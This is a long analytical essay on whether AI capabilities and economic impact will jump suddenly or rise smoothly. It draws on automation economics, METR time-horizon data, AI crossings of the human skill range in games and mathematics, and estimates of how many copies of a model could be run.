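Unlike boats and guns, AI has a threshold at which it can do a job without any people. Below that threshold, a person still does some of the work, and AI's strengths help only as far as that person can use them. AI Impacts' *uneven skills* argument is that an AI good enough to replace someone will already be far better than people at many parts of the job. The *full automation* argument, which Christiano answers in his 2018 essay, is that output may leap once a process no longer has to wait for people.

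### Uneven skills

The first argument has four steps:

1. A job takes many abilities, and an AI needs a minimum of each one to replace the worker.
2. AI does not have the same strengths as people, so it will reach some of these minimums long before others.
3. By the time its weakest ability is good enough, many of the others will be far beyond human level.
4. Those abilities may therefore jump when AI takes over the job.

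Suppose AI is eight times as good as a person at one part of a job, equally good at a second and an eighth as good at a third. If all three abilities double every year, then after three years AI reaches human level at the third part and can take the job, and it is 64 times as good as a person at the first. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Cyclists' safety could then jump when such cars became common.

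AI Impacts replied that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are fairly common and large jumps are rare, so replacements can't cause large jumps very often.

Its second reply was that new technology can usually help people before it replaces them, though this is less efficient than using a system designed to work alone. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so cars will not suddenly get better at navigation when computers start driving. But the group conceded that people cannot use every strength a computer has. If a computer is very fast but can't drive safely, people can't combine its speed with their own steering.

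AI Impacts considered the argument successfully countered unless it had missed a pattern of such jumps elsewhere or there were other reasons to expect them from AI. It thought it might have missed such jumps because they could look like a measure first rising from zero.

AI Impacts' own investigation in 2020 found some jumps of this kind. Telegraphs, aeroplanes and missiles were already fast, but their speed was no help in crossing an ocean until they had enough range. The four jumps that followed were all in speed, the strength that AI Impacts had said people could not borrow. They came from only two of the 38 trends, so the pattern is still uncommon, but the group was too confident in its verdict for jobs in which speed matters.

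AI's skills may also be growing more uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). If the gap keeps growing, an AI that can finally handle the open-ended parts of a job will be even further ahead of people on the rest.

### Removing the last person

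Christiano replies to the full automation argument that AI will take over more and more of the work in a process before people leave it entirely. By the time the last people leave, they will be improving the process only modestly and will not be holding it back much.

Yudkowsky thought the question had little to do with his own view, but he objected in Yudkowsky and Christiano that neither horses nor human Go players were replaced this way. Both did the whole job until something else did it without them. Nobody built cars in which a horse supplied the last 5% of the pull, and a professional's advice would not help a Go program that can beat every professional.

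The horse example shows that a replacement need not begin as an assistant, but it does not show that the change was sudden. Cars and horses shared the roads for decades while cars became cheaper and more reliable. Go is a better example of a sudden change, though it is unusual work because one player has to choose every move. Even in games the change can be gradual. For some years after chess programs overtook the best human players, a person and a program working together could beat programs playing alone.

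In the same discussion, Christiano treated total output as a sum, *x* + *y*, where people produce *x* and AI produces *y*. If *y* grows faster, growth in the total speeds up noticeably around the point where AI produces as much as people do, but the total never jumps. A sum is the right model when people and AI can do the same work side by side, but not when a project needs both and each has to wait for the other.

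### The arithmetic of the last step

Suppose AI can do a share *f* of a project in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace. The project then takes 1 − *f* of the time it used to, so:

speed-up = 1/(1 − *f*)

If AI does its share *k* times as fast as people would have, the formula becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*). Computer engineers know it as Amdahl's law.

| Share of work automated | AI takes no time | AI is 1,000 times as fast | AI is 10 times as fast |
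|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 91 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No limit | 1,000 | 10 |

Christiano's reply works if AI is 10 times as fast as people, because automating the last 1% of the work then makes the project only 9% faster. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, automating the last 1% makes the project 11 times faster, because the person doing that 1% was taking up 91% of the time. The two arguments for a jump therefore support each other. If AI is much faster than people before it can do the whole job, most of that speed is wasted until the last of the work is automated.

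Whether this counts as a jump also depends on how the human share of the work shrinks. If it halves every year, the speed-up goes from 2 to 4 to 8, and progress is steep but steady until AI's own speed becomes the limit. Suppose instead that AI is 1,000 times as fast as people and takes over another 10% of the original work each year. The speed-up then goes 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 9.9, and jumps to 1,000 in the year AI takes over the last of the work. That is nearly six years earlier than if the latest doubling had continued each year, and ten and a half years earlier than if the speed-up had kept growing at its average rate over the previous four years.

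History looks more like the halving path, but much slower. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated the share of tasks in American private business that still needed human labour. It fell from 67% in 1950 to 45% in 1975, 28% in 2000 and 19% in 2023, or by roughly a third every 25 years. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge when machines took them over, a step they call heroic. Even if the figures are right, they describe specialised machines, and an AI with very general abilities might take over many of the remaining tasks at once.

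The same economists offer a more formal version of Christiano's reply. When machines improve continuously, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. On this account, output starts to grow faster when the last worker leaves, but it doesn't jump.

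However, the firm has to be free to switch at that moment. If the law requires a person to approve every decision, AI may be far cheaper and faster by the time the law changes. The same happens if AI cannot do the last task at all until a new model does it well.

### When people can move to the remaining work

The speed-up formula assumes that when AI saves people time, they can spend it on the steps AI can't do, but they can't always do that. For example, a law firm might have nine employees who draft contracts and one who approves them. If AI takes over the drafting and the drafters can learn to approve contracts, the firm can produce ten times as many. If only the original approver is qualified, the firm saves nine salaries but produces no more contracts. Its output then rises only when AI can approve contracts too, and the whole increase comes at once.

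*Weak point in most important century full automation*, a page on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, considers AI systems that can propose and run experiments but can't get regulatory clearance for them. The 1% of the work that AI couldn't do quickly might then hold back everything else. Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on a similar case, in which AI speeds up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano answered that he was predicting the speed of the whole system, including delays, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers always set the pace.

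People who stay can also become more useful. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, discusses Dario Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend the day on strategy and on understanding what clients want. Gans points out that the firm could also employ fewer lawyers. Much depends on whether lower prices and better service bring in enough new clients.

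Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which overall quality is the quality of each task multiplied together, so doing one task badly reduces the value of doing the others well. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

A simplified example shows how this affects the last step. Suppose a worker divides the day equally among three tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If each task has a quality of 1, the quality of the whole, which is the product of the three, is also 1. A machine that does one task half as well still improves the result, because the worker now spends 50% more time on each of the other two, and 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 1.13.

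If machines now do two of the tasks at quality *a*, the worker gives the whole day to the third and does it at quality 3, so the total is 3*a*². Without the worker it would be *a*³, which is higher only if *a* is more than 3. Machines have to be three times as good as the worker originally was before removing the worker makes sense. At that point the two totals are equal, so the total doesn't jump, but from then on it grows with the cube of *a* instead of the square. Jones and Tonetti likewise find that switching brings no immediate gain but changes the rate of growth.

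Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate in sudden steps even when the technology improves smoothly. Automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating another, so a firm may profit more by waiting and automating several together.

The order of the steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies *chains*, runs of neighbouring steps that AI carries out without a person in between. Suppose a job has nine steps of an hour each, and a person needs half an hour to set up and check each chain. If AI can do every step but the fifth, there are two chains, and the person works for two hours (one on the fifth step and half an hour on each chain). Once AI can do the fifth step too, there is one chain and the person works for only half an hour, which makes them four times as productive. Demirer and colleagues found that AI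 was more likely to carry out a step if it also carried out the neighbouring ones.

Firms can respond by changing which tasks each job includes. If AI starts to read medical images, a hospital might combine a radiologist's remaining work with checking the AI, or give the two tasks to different specialists. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that smooth technical change mostly alters the content of jobs gradually, and that moving the boundaries between jobs saves little at first. Sudden reorganisation comes when the number of separate jobs changes or when firms standardise how work passes between them.

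Real firms may adopt AI more slowly than these models suggest. The ‘tech economics’ directory on Gwern.net describes existing companies as so dependent on human workers that they must redesign themselves to benefit from new technology. This slows partial automation more than full replacement, because an AI that can do all of someone's job can take over that person's inbox and deadlines without the firm redesigning anything. If AI goes from helpful to fully capable within a few years, many firms may skip the stage in which it assists people. Christiano and AI Impacts rely on that stage when they argue that the gains will be spread out over time.

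### What has happened in programming

Programming is a useful test because AI can already do much of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

The speed-up formula could explain such a difference if coding had been about 36% of the work. Making coding 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, would then raise releases by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and agreeing to release it. The calculation is rough, since coding activity is not the same as coding speed and 180% was the top of the range.

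These results fit the gradualist view that AI helps people before it replaces them and that each improvement adds a little to the final product. They also show how the steps people still do can hold back a large gain. If AI learned to do those steps as fast as it writes code, releases could rise much more than they have so far. Kapoor and colleagues' distinction suggests why this hasn't happened. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests more easily than it can check whether the program was worth building.

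### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists have applied similar reasoning to national output. Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer gives each of us about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can then invert it in an instant.

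Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy:

gain = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. At zero, extra output from one task is useless without more of all the others. At 1 or above, infinite productivity in even a small part of the economy would make total output infinite. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula is the same as the simple speed-up formula. Jones and Tonetti think 0.3 is more realistic:

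| Share of the economy automated | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so even infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% or less. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the cognitive work AI might do makes up a third of the economy. Automating it perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

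This formula leaves the amount of work on all other tasks unchanged, so the people AI replaces contribute nothing more. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double, and the same model would give a gain of about 48%. But retraining an economist as an electrician takes time, so the true gain would probably start near the formula's lower figure and rise.

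Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas speed up automation. If machines improve at the pace they have in American business as a whole, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If they improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Real output can't be infinite, so the model must break down around then.

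This result supports part of the full automation argument. In the model, explosive growth comes only after the last weak links have gone. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. But growth accelerates for decades before the explosion, so the explosion is not a jump. In the slower simulation, an economy heading for full automation looks the same for 75 years as one that will never get there, so ordinary growth figures would give little warning of which future was coming.

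The authors call their numbers preliminary, and several are guesses. They chose the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year, by introspection. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because AI may be general enough to remove the weak links much sooner than earlier machines did.

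Another objection in the same reply is that the set of tasks needed for production may not be fixed. Economists often allow it to change. In a framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Gans summarises, machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new ones that people do better. If innovation keeps creating such tasks, people may always have some role in production. But new tasks won't preserve that role if an AI can also do each one as soon as someone invents it.

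How much growth jumps when the last bottleneck is removed depends heavily on σ. *LAIbor Economics* (Autor 2026), a set of MIT lecture slides, describes the arrival of transformative AI as a "phase transition" and uses a formula with σ = 1 for the period before it. If α is the share of tasks for which people are still the bottleneck, output grows in proportion to computing power raised to the power 1 − α. If computing power doubles every year and the number of workers stays the same, output grows by 41% a year when α is 50%, by 87% when it is 10%, and by 100% when it is zero. Removing the last bottleneck matters much less here than in Jones and Tonetti's model because growth is already very fast by then.

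### From 20% to 100%

A steep rise could be as hard to cope with as a jump, so it matters how long the change from partial to full automation takes. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they actually do so.

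Davidson chose 20% because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

He treated the problem as a journey and divided distance by speed. The distance is how much more *effective compute* it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The speed depends on how fast algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and companies spend more on training. He then built up the estimate in stages:

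| What the calculation includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple model | 8 |
| A more careful model of human investment, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| Help from AI with research and with the rest of the economy | 5 |
| Uncertainty about all the inputs (median result) | About 3 |

The simple model assumes that effective compute rises tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. The last stage shortens the estimate, partly because the largest gaps are impossible if human-level AI is easy to build, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

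The simulations gave a 10% chance that the change would take less than about ten months and a 10% chance that it would take more than 12.5 years. Davidson's own median was also three years, but he widened the range to between about four months and 20 years because the model left out some kinds of sudden progress as well as delays in training and deploying AI.

The model assumes that AI improves continuously with research and computing power, so its result isn't evidence against a jump, but it does show how fast things could move without one. If the automated share rises evenly from 20% to 100% over three years, people adopt AI at once, and AI works 1,000 times as fast as people, the speed-up formula gives a speed-up of about 3.7 times one year before full automation, 43 times one month before, and 1,000 times at full automation. Delays in adoption would slow this down, and Jones and Tonetti's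 lower value of σ would make the early gains smaller. But the calculation shows how smooth progress in what AI can do could produce most of its effect on output in a few weeks.

An AI with very uneven skills could do great harm while people still have to do much of the ordinary work in the economy. Jones notes that weak links may slow AI's benefits but speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can be enough to break a chain. For example, someone could misuse an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

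## How wide the range of human ability is

AI Impacts objected that the payoff threshold argument gives no reason to single out AI. The *human-competition threshold* argument gives one. People do nearly all of the world's intellectual work, so an AI slightly worse than people might have little value, while one slightly better could take over all of that work at once. This could happen even if there is no natural level of intelligence at which a mind suddenly becomes much more useful. AI Impacts notes that a technology rarely overtakes anything as widespread and important as humans.

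How suddenly AI would replace workers depends partly on how much their ability varies. Suppose 1,000 workers do a task, an AI costs as much as one of them, and employers choose whichever produces more. If every worker produces 100 units a day, an AI that produces 99 replaces nobody and one that produces 101 replaces everybody. If the workers' output instead ranges evenly from 50 to 150, each extra unit the AI produces within that range replaces ten more people. An AI that improves by 10 units a year then takes ten years to go from replacing nobody to replacing everybody.

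AI Impacts replied that people have many levels of skill, so "competing with humans" is not a single threshold. It doubted that humans are all very close to one another in any real sense. Even competing with one particular person probably has no single threshold, because an AI may be better than that person at some tasks and worse at others. For example, an AI might summarise documents better than a lawyer but negotiate worse. The lawyer would then keep part of the work, unless someone had to hire one or the other for everything.

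AI Impacts called the argument weak, but said it would reconsider if humans turned out to differ very little in some mental ability that matters for almost everything.

These replies work well for ordinary jobs, where people can earn a living without being the best, but less well for contests. A chess program that beats 90% of players does not win the world title, and an AI that tried to seize power would have to defeat governments, not the average person. In such cases only the top of the human range matters, and AI could pass that level quickly no matter how widely human ability varies.

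### Two pictures of the range

Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias that people misjudge differences in intelligence because they mostly compare humans with other humans. He put the "village idiot" and Einstein very close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains what this would mean for AI. Someone who assumes that levels of intelligence are evenly spaced might expect AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky's picture is right, an AI that matched an average person on 1 January 2040 might match Einstein on 2 January.

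In the other picture, humans are so far above other animals that the differences among humans are also large. Slate Star Codex illustrates this with a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the least able person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI started at zero and gained 4 points a year, it would match the chimpanzee after 5 years, the least able person after 12.5 and Einstein after 50, so it would spend three quarters of that time within the human range.

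*How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* points out that the width of the range affects how much time people have between the arrival of AI that matters economically and the arrival of AI that could threaten human survival. If the range is wide, they might have years to study systems of roughly human ability and correct their faults.

Human brains differ much less from one another than from the brains of other animals, which seems to favour Yudkowsky's picture. Grace replied that this similarity is weak evidence of how hard a brain is to improve. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, some of which make people less able. You can often make a machine worse by breaking a random part, but you can't expect to make it better by adding one. So two people might differ by only a few small faults, even if engineers would need decades to get an AI from the weaker person's ability to the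 stronger person's. Slate Star Codex found this explanation incomplete, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed far greater than the gap between that person and Einstein.

The answer also depends on whether we compare scores by ratio or by difference. On one rough measure of intelligence, which compares brain size with body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice and humans only three times as high as chimpanzees, but the difference in points is larger between chimpanzees and humans (5) than between mice and chimpanzees (2).

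Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the units used to measure AI's abilities are not equal in size, unlike degrees Celsius, so a graph can make the same advance look like a leap or a small step. The time AI takes to get from one human level to another does not depend on such units, but it does depend on which people and tasks one chooses.

Slate Star Codex also raised a worrying implication of a wide human range. If natural selection produced such a vast range in a short time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Similarly, a hydrogen bomb is very hard to invent, but its makers can then build a bigger one by adding hydrogen. AI progress up to 2017 had not followed this pattern, since improving chess programs and self-driving cars took a lot of work.

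### Christiano's prediction

In September 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better. Christiano thought AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks, though he was not sure they could turn this into a bet (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field until its output was comparable to people's. He guessed that its impact would then take about a year to double, rather than weeks.

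Yudkowsky did not see how to graph AI's overall progress. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task needs, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of spending. Yudkowsky thought the computing power needed would be "cool" to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

### From beginner to champion

In October 2020, AI Impacts published results on how long computers took to cross the human range in several tasks. Chess took the longest. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about the level of a human beginner. In 2006, a program's rating passed the highest any human had achieved.

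AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives a similar figure for draughts, and its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives over 30 years for Go. AI Impacts (2020) lists two other results, one for the computer game StarCraft and one for recognizing objects in ImageNet photographs.

| Task | Part of the human range | Years to cross |
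|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human (1957–2006) | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner to about the best human (about 1956–1994) | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human (before 1987–2017) | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

The dates are approximate, since AI Impacts found no reliable source for early chess ratings and called its draughts data somewhat unreliable. The chess crossing would shorten to 40 years if it ended in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but one match does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Even so, the crossing took about two decades or more in four of the five tasks, which fits Christiano's prediction much better than Yudkowsky's picture.

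Chess ratings also show how wide the human range can be. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200, while Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882. Every 400-point gap multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so Carlsen's lead over a beginner corresponds to odds of about 160,000 to 1.

Chess computers gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when they reached 3,558. Their ratings jumped in 2007, just above human level, but the average pace was similar in the two periods. Human level was therefore not a special threshold, at least in chess.

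Go programs improved less evenly. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old child. According to Slate Star Codex, there was still no program in September 2015 that had beaten a professional without a head start. Six months later, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. A program can therefore stay in the lower part of the human range for decades and then quickly pass the top of it.

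The studies cover only a few tasks, mostly games with clear winners. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to measure more crossings of the human range, but its focus shifted to why machines do better or worse than people, partly because researchers had tested programs on some tasks only against experts. Without results for ordinary people, nobody can tell when the crossing began.

### Why some crossings are shorter

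The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on two things:

crossing time = width of the range ÷ speed of progress

AI may cross the human range quickly because people's abilities are close together or because AI is improving fast. If the best performer on some measure is 1,000 times as good as the worst, AI must double its performance about ten times to cross the range. That takes ten years if AI doubles its performance every year, but two and a half years if it doubles every three months, even though the range is equally wide.

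The ImageNet crossing was short partly because it covered only the distance between untrained and trained people, who can all recognise objects. The chess studies started with beginners, who play very badly. Slate Star Codex suggests this is because the brain evolved for other purposes, so most people have to play chess slowly and indirectly, like someone building a calculator out of blocks inside a computer game. But driving uses abilities much closer to those the brain evolved for, and in 2017 self-driving cars still seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers. Slate Star Codex says uneven skills might explain part of this, since a car can have superhuman reflexes and still handle ice badly.

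How fast AI improves depends on the method as well as on effort and funding. One commenter on Slate Star Codex noted that early chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth, which took exponentially more computation the further ahead they looked. If each extra move took six times as much computation and computers doubled in power every two years, programs could look one move further about every five years. Exponential growth in computing power would then produce only steady progress in chess. AlphaGo improved faster because it learned to ignore obviously bad moves.

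Progress from a new method does not always continue at its initial pace. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) found that deep learning brought a sharp advance in image recognition, but improvement then seemed to level off near human accuracy. Deep learning also brought a sharp advance in speech recognition, after which accuracy improved steadily but stayed far below human level.

How fast language models improve at a task depends heavily on whether a computer can check the answers. If it can, developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it for correct solutions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had recently sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up as much.

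### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers timed people with relevant expertise and tested models on the same tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

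The pace has since increased. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

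Going from a one-hour horizon to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, which would have taken 33 months at the old pace. It took 20, so AI got 13 months ahead of the old trend, over many models rather than in one step. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought much larger training runs might raise horizons to eight hours by August 2025. Instead he saw somewhat faster progress and no very large jumps.

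One of the biggest recent steps came in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about twelve hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At seven months per doubling, that gain would have taken almost nine months, so Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of the trend. Its true horizon could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would have put it only about two years ahead. To be ten years ahead, it would have needed a horizon of more than 100 years.

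The pace of progress is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours would become about 12 or 62 hours, though either change equals only about four months of progress at the current pace.

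A time horizon suggests how quickly AI might cross the human range on similar work. It doesn't show where AI falls within that range, because someone who finishes a 27-hour task is not necessarily cleverer than someone who finishes a one-hour task. If the best people are ten times as productive as the weakest, and AI's productivity also doubles every 3.6 months, AI would cross the range in a year. With a new model every two and a half months, that is about five models. Each would be only a little better than the last, but people would have little time to respond.

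Other kinds of work may take longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR's tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs and that AI does worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two tests of judgment from METR's latest update. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

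*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, with data on work inside AI companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, work inside OpenAI would lag the benchmarks by a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the benchmark trend, so the lag may be longer.

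### From school competitions to famous problems

AI has crossed most of the human range in mathematics in a few years. In 2020 the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do simple arithmetic. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The problem concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

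Yudkowsky agreed in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. But he pointed out that AI had covered it in about five years, less than 7% of its 75-year history, and had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024. The move from the Olympiad to Navier–Stokes took another 14 months. That is far slower than the single day in Slate Star Codex's example, but far faster than any of the crossings of the human range in games.

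The famous proofs may also amount to a jump in mathematics as a whole. Both problems were among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. People had solved one of the seven in 26 years, so at that rate each new solution represents about 26 years of progress. However, one earlier solution is too little to establish a trend, and counting solved problems leaves out partial progress towards a proof.

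This is the best recent support for the human-competition argument. A proof counts as new only if nobody has already found it, so an AI slightly worse than the best mathematicians would solve few famous open problems, while one slightly better could solve several in quick succession. AI's mathematical ability could therefore improve smoothly and still cause a jump in the number of problems solved, as aeroplanes improved for years before they could cross the Atlantic.

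AI may have progressed more gradually on other measures of mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, which suggests that it also helps with much ordinary research. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had argued in September that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. By that standard, AI might still have much of the range of human ability to cross.

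The Navier–Stokes result also does not show that a single AI had overtaken the best mathematicians. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, though OpenAI denies having seen that work. OpenAI also used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

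## Copying a finished system onto many machines

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were copies of one model. AI Impacts' *deployment scaling* argument starts from the fact that copying software costs almost nothing. The first human-level AI may take decades of research, but making a second takes very little extra effort, so there could soon be an enormous number of them. The total amount of intelligence in the world, or at least the amount outside human brains, would then jump.

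The *train versus test* argument gives another reason to expect enough hardware for all these copies. Developers use computing power to search for a good design, train a system with it, and run the trained system. AI Impacts notes that people tend to assume searching takes much more computing power than training, and training much more than running. If they are right, anyone who has enough hardware for the search could run a vast number of copies once it succeeds.

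### How many copies the training hardware could run

The number of copies depends on how much computation goes into training and how much a copy needs to do a person's work:

years of human work = *T*/(*c* × *n* × 250)

Here *T* is the computation used in training, *c* is the computation needed to produce one token (a word or part of a word), *n* is the number of tokens the AI needs to do a day's work, and 250 is the number of working days in a year.

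The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that running GPT-5 takes 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. It estimates the number of tokens in a day's work in two ways. The first is based on people thinking at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second is based on METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million a day.

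| Tokens for a day's work | Years of work at 100 billion operations per token | Years of work at 600 billion operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 83 million | 14 million |
| 800,000 | 25 million | 4.2 million |
| 8 million | 2.5 million | 420,000 |

The computation used to train Grok 4 could therefore run about 10 million copies of a model like GPT-5 for a year each, though the true figure could be more than 20 times lower or eight times higher. These copies could do only what GPT-5 can do. Chips also tend to run models inefficiently (Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% of their theoretical capacity), so the same chips might take longer to run the copies than they took to train Grok 4.

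Most other estimates are in the millions or higher. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

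### What the copies replace

AI Impacts does not dispute that there could be a great many copies. It replies that almost every product, especially software, takes much less effort to copy than to make the first time, so if easy copying caused jumps in progress, we would see them in almost every kind of product.

Jumps in progress from copying a finished system onto many machines are rare because a new product usually replaces one that is slightly worse and already has many copies. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each already has one that is nearly as good. People are also in no hurry to switch.

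Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, each of which does 90% as much work as a person, and replaces them with a million copies of a human-level model. The number of human-level AIs goes from zero to a million, but the amount of work rises only from 900,000 people's worth to a million, or by 11%. With *N* copies before and after, and output per copy rising from *q*₁ to *q*₂, the total grows by a factor of:

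(*N* × *q*₂)/(*N* × *q*₁) = *q*₂/*q*₁

Because the number of copies cancels out, AI Impacts concluded that the deployment scaling argument seemed to rest on a confusion. Copying can enlarge the effects of an existing jump, but the group found it hard to see how copying could create one.

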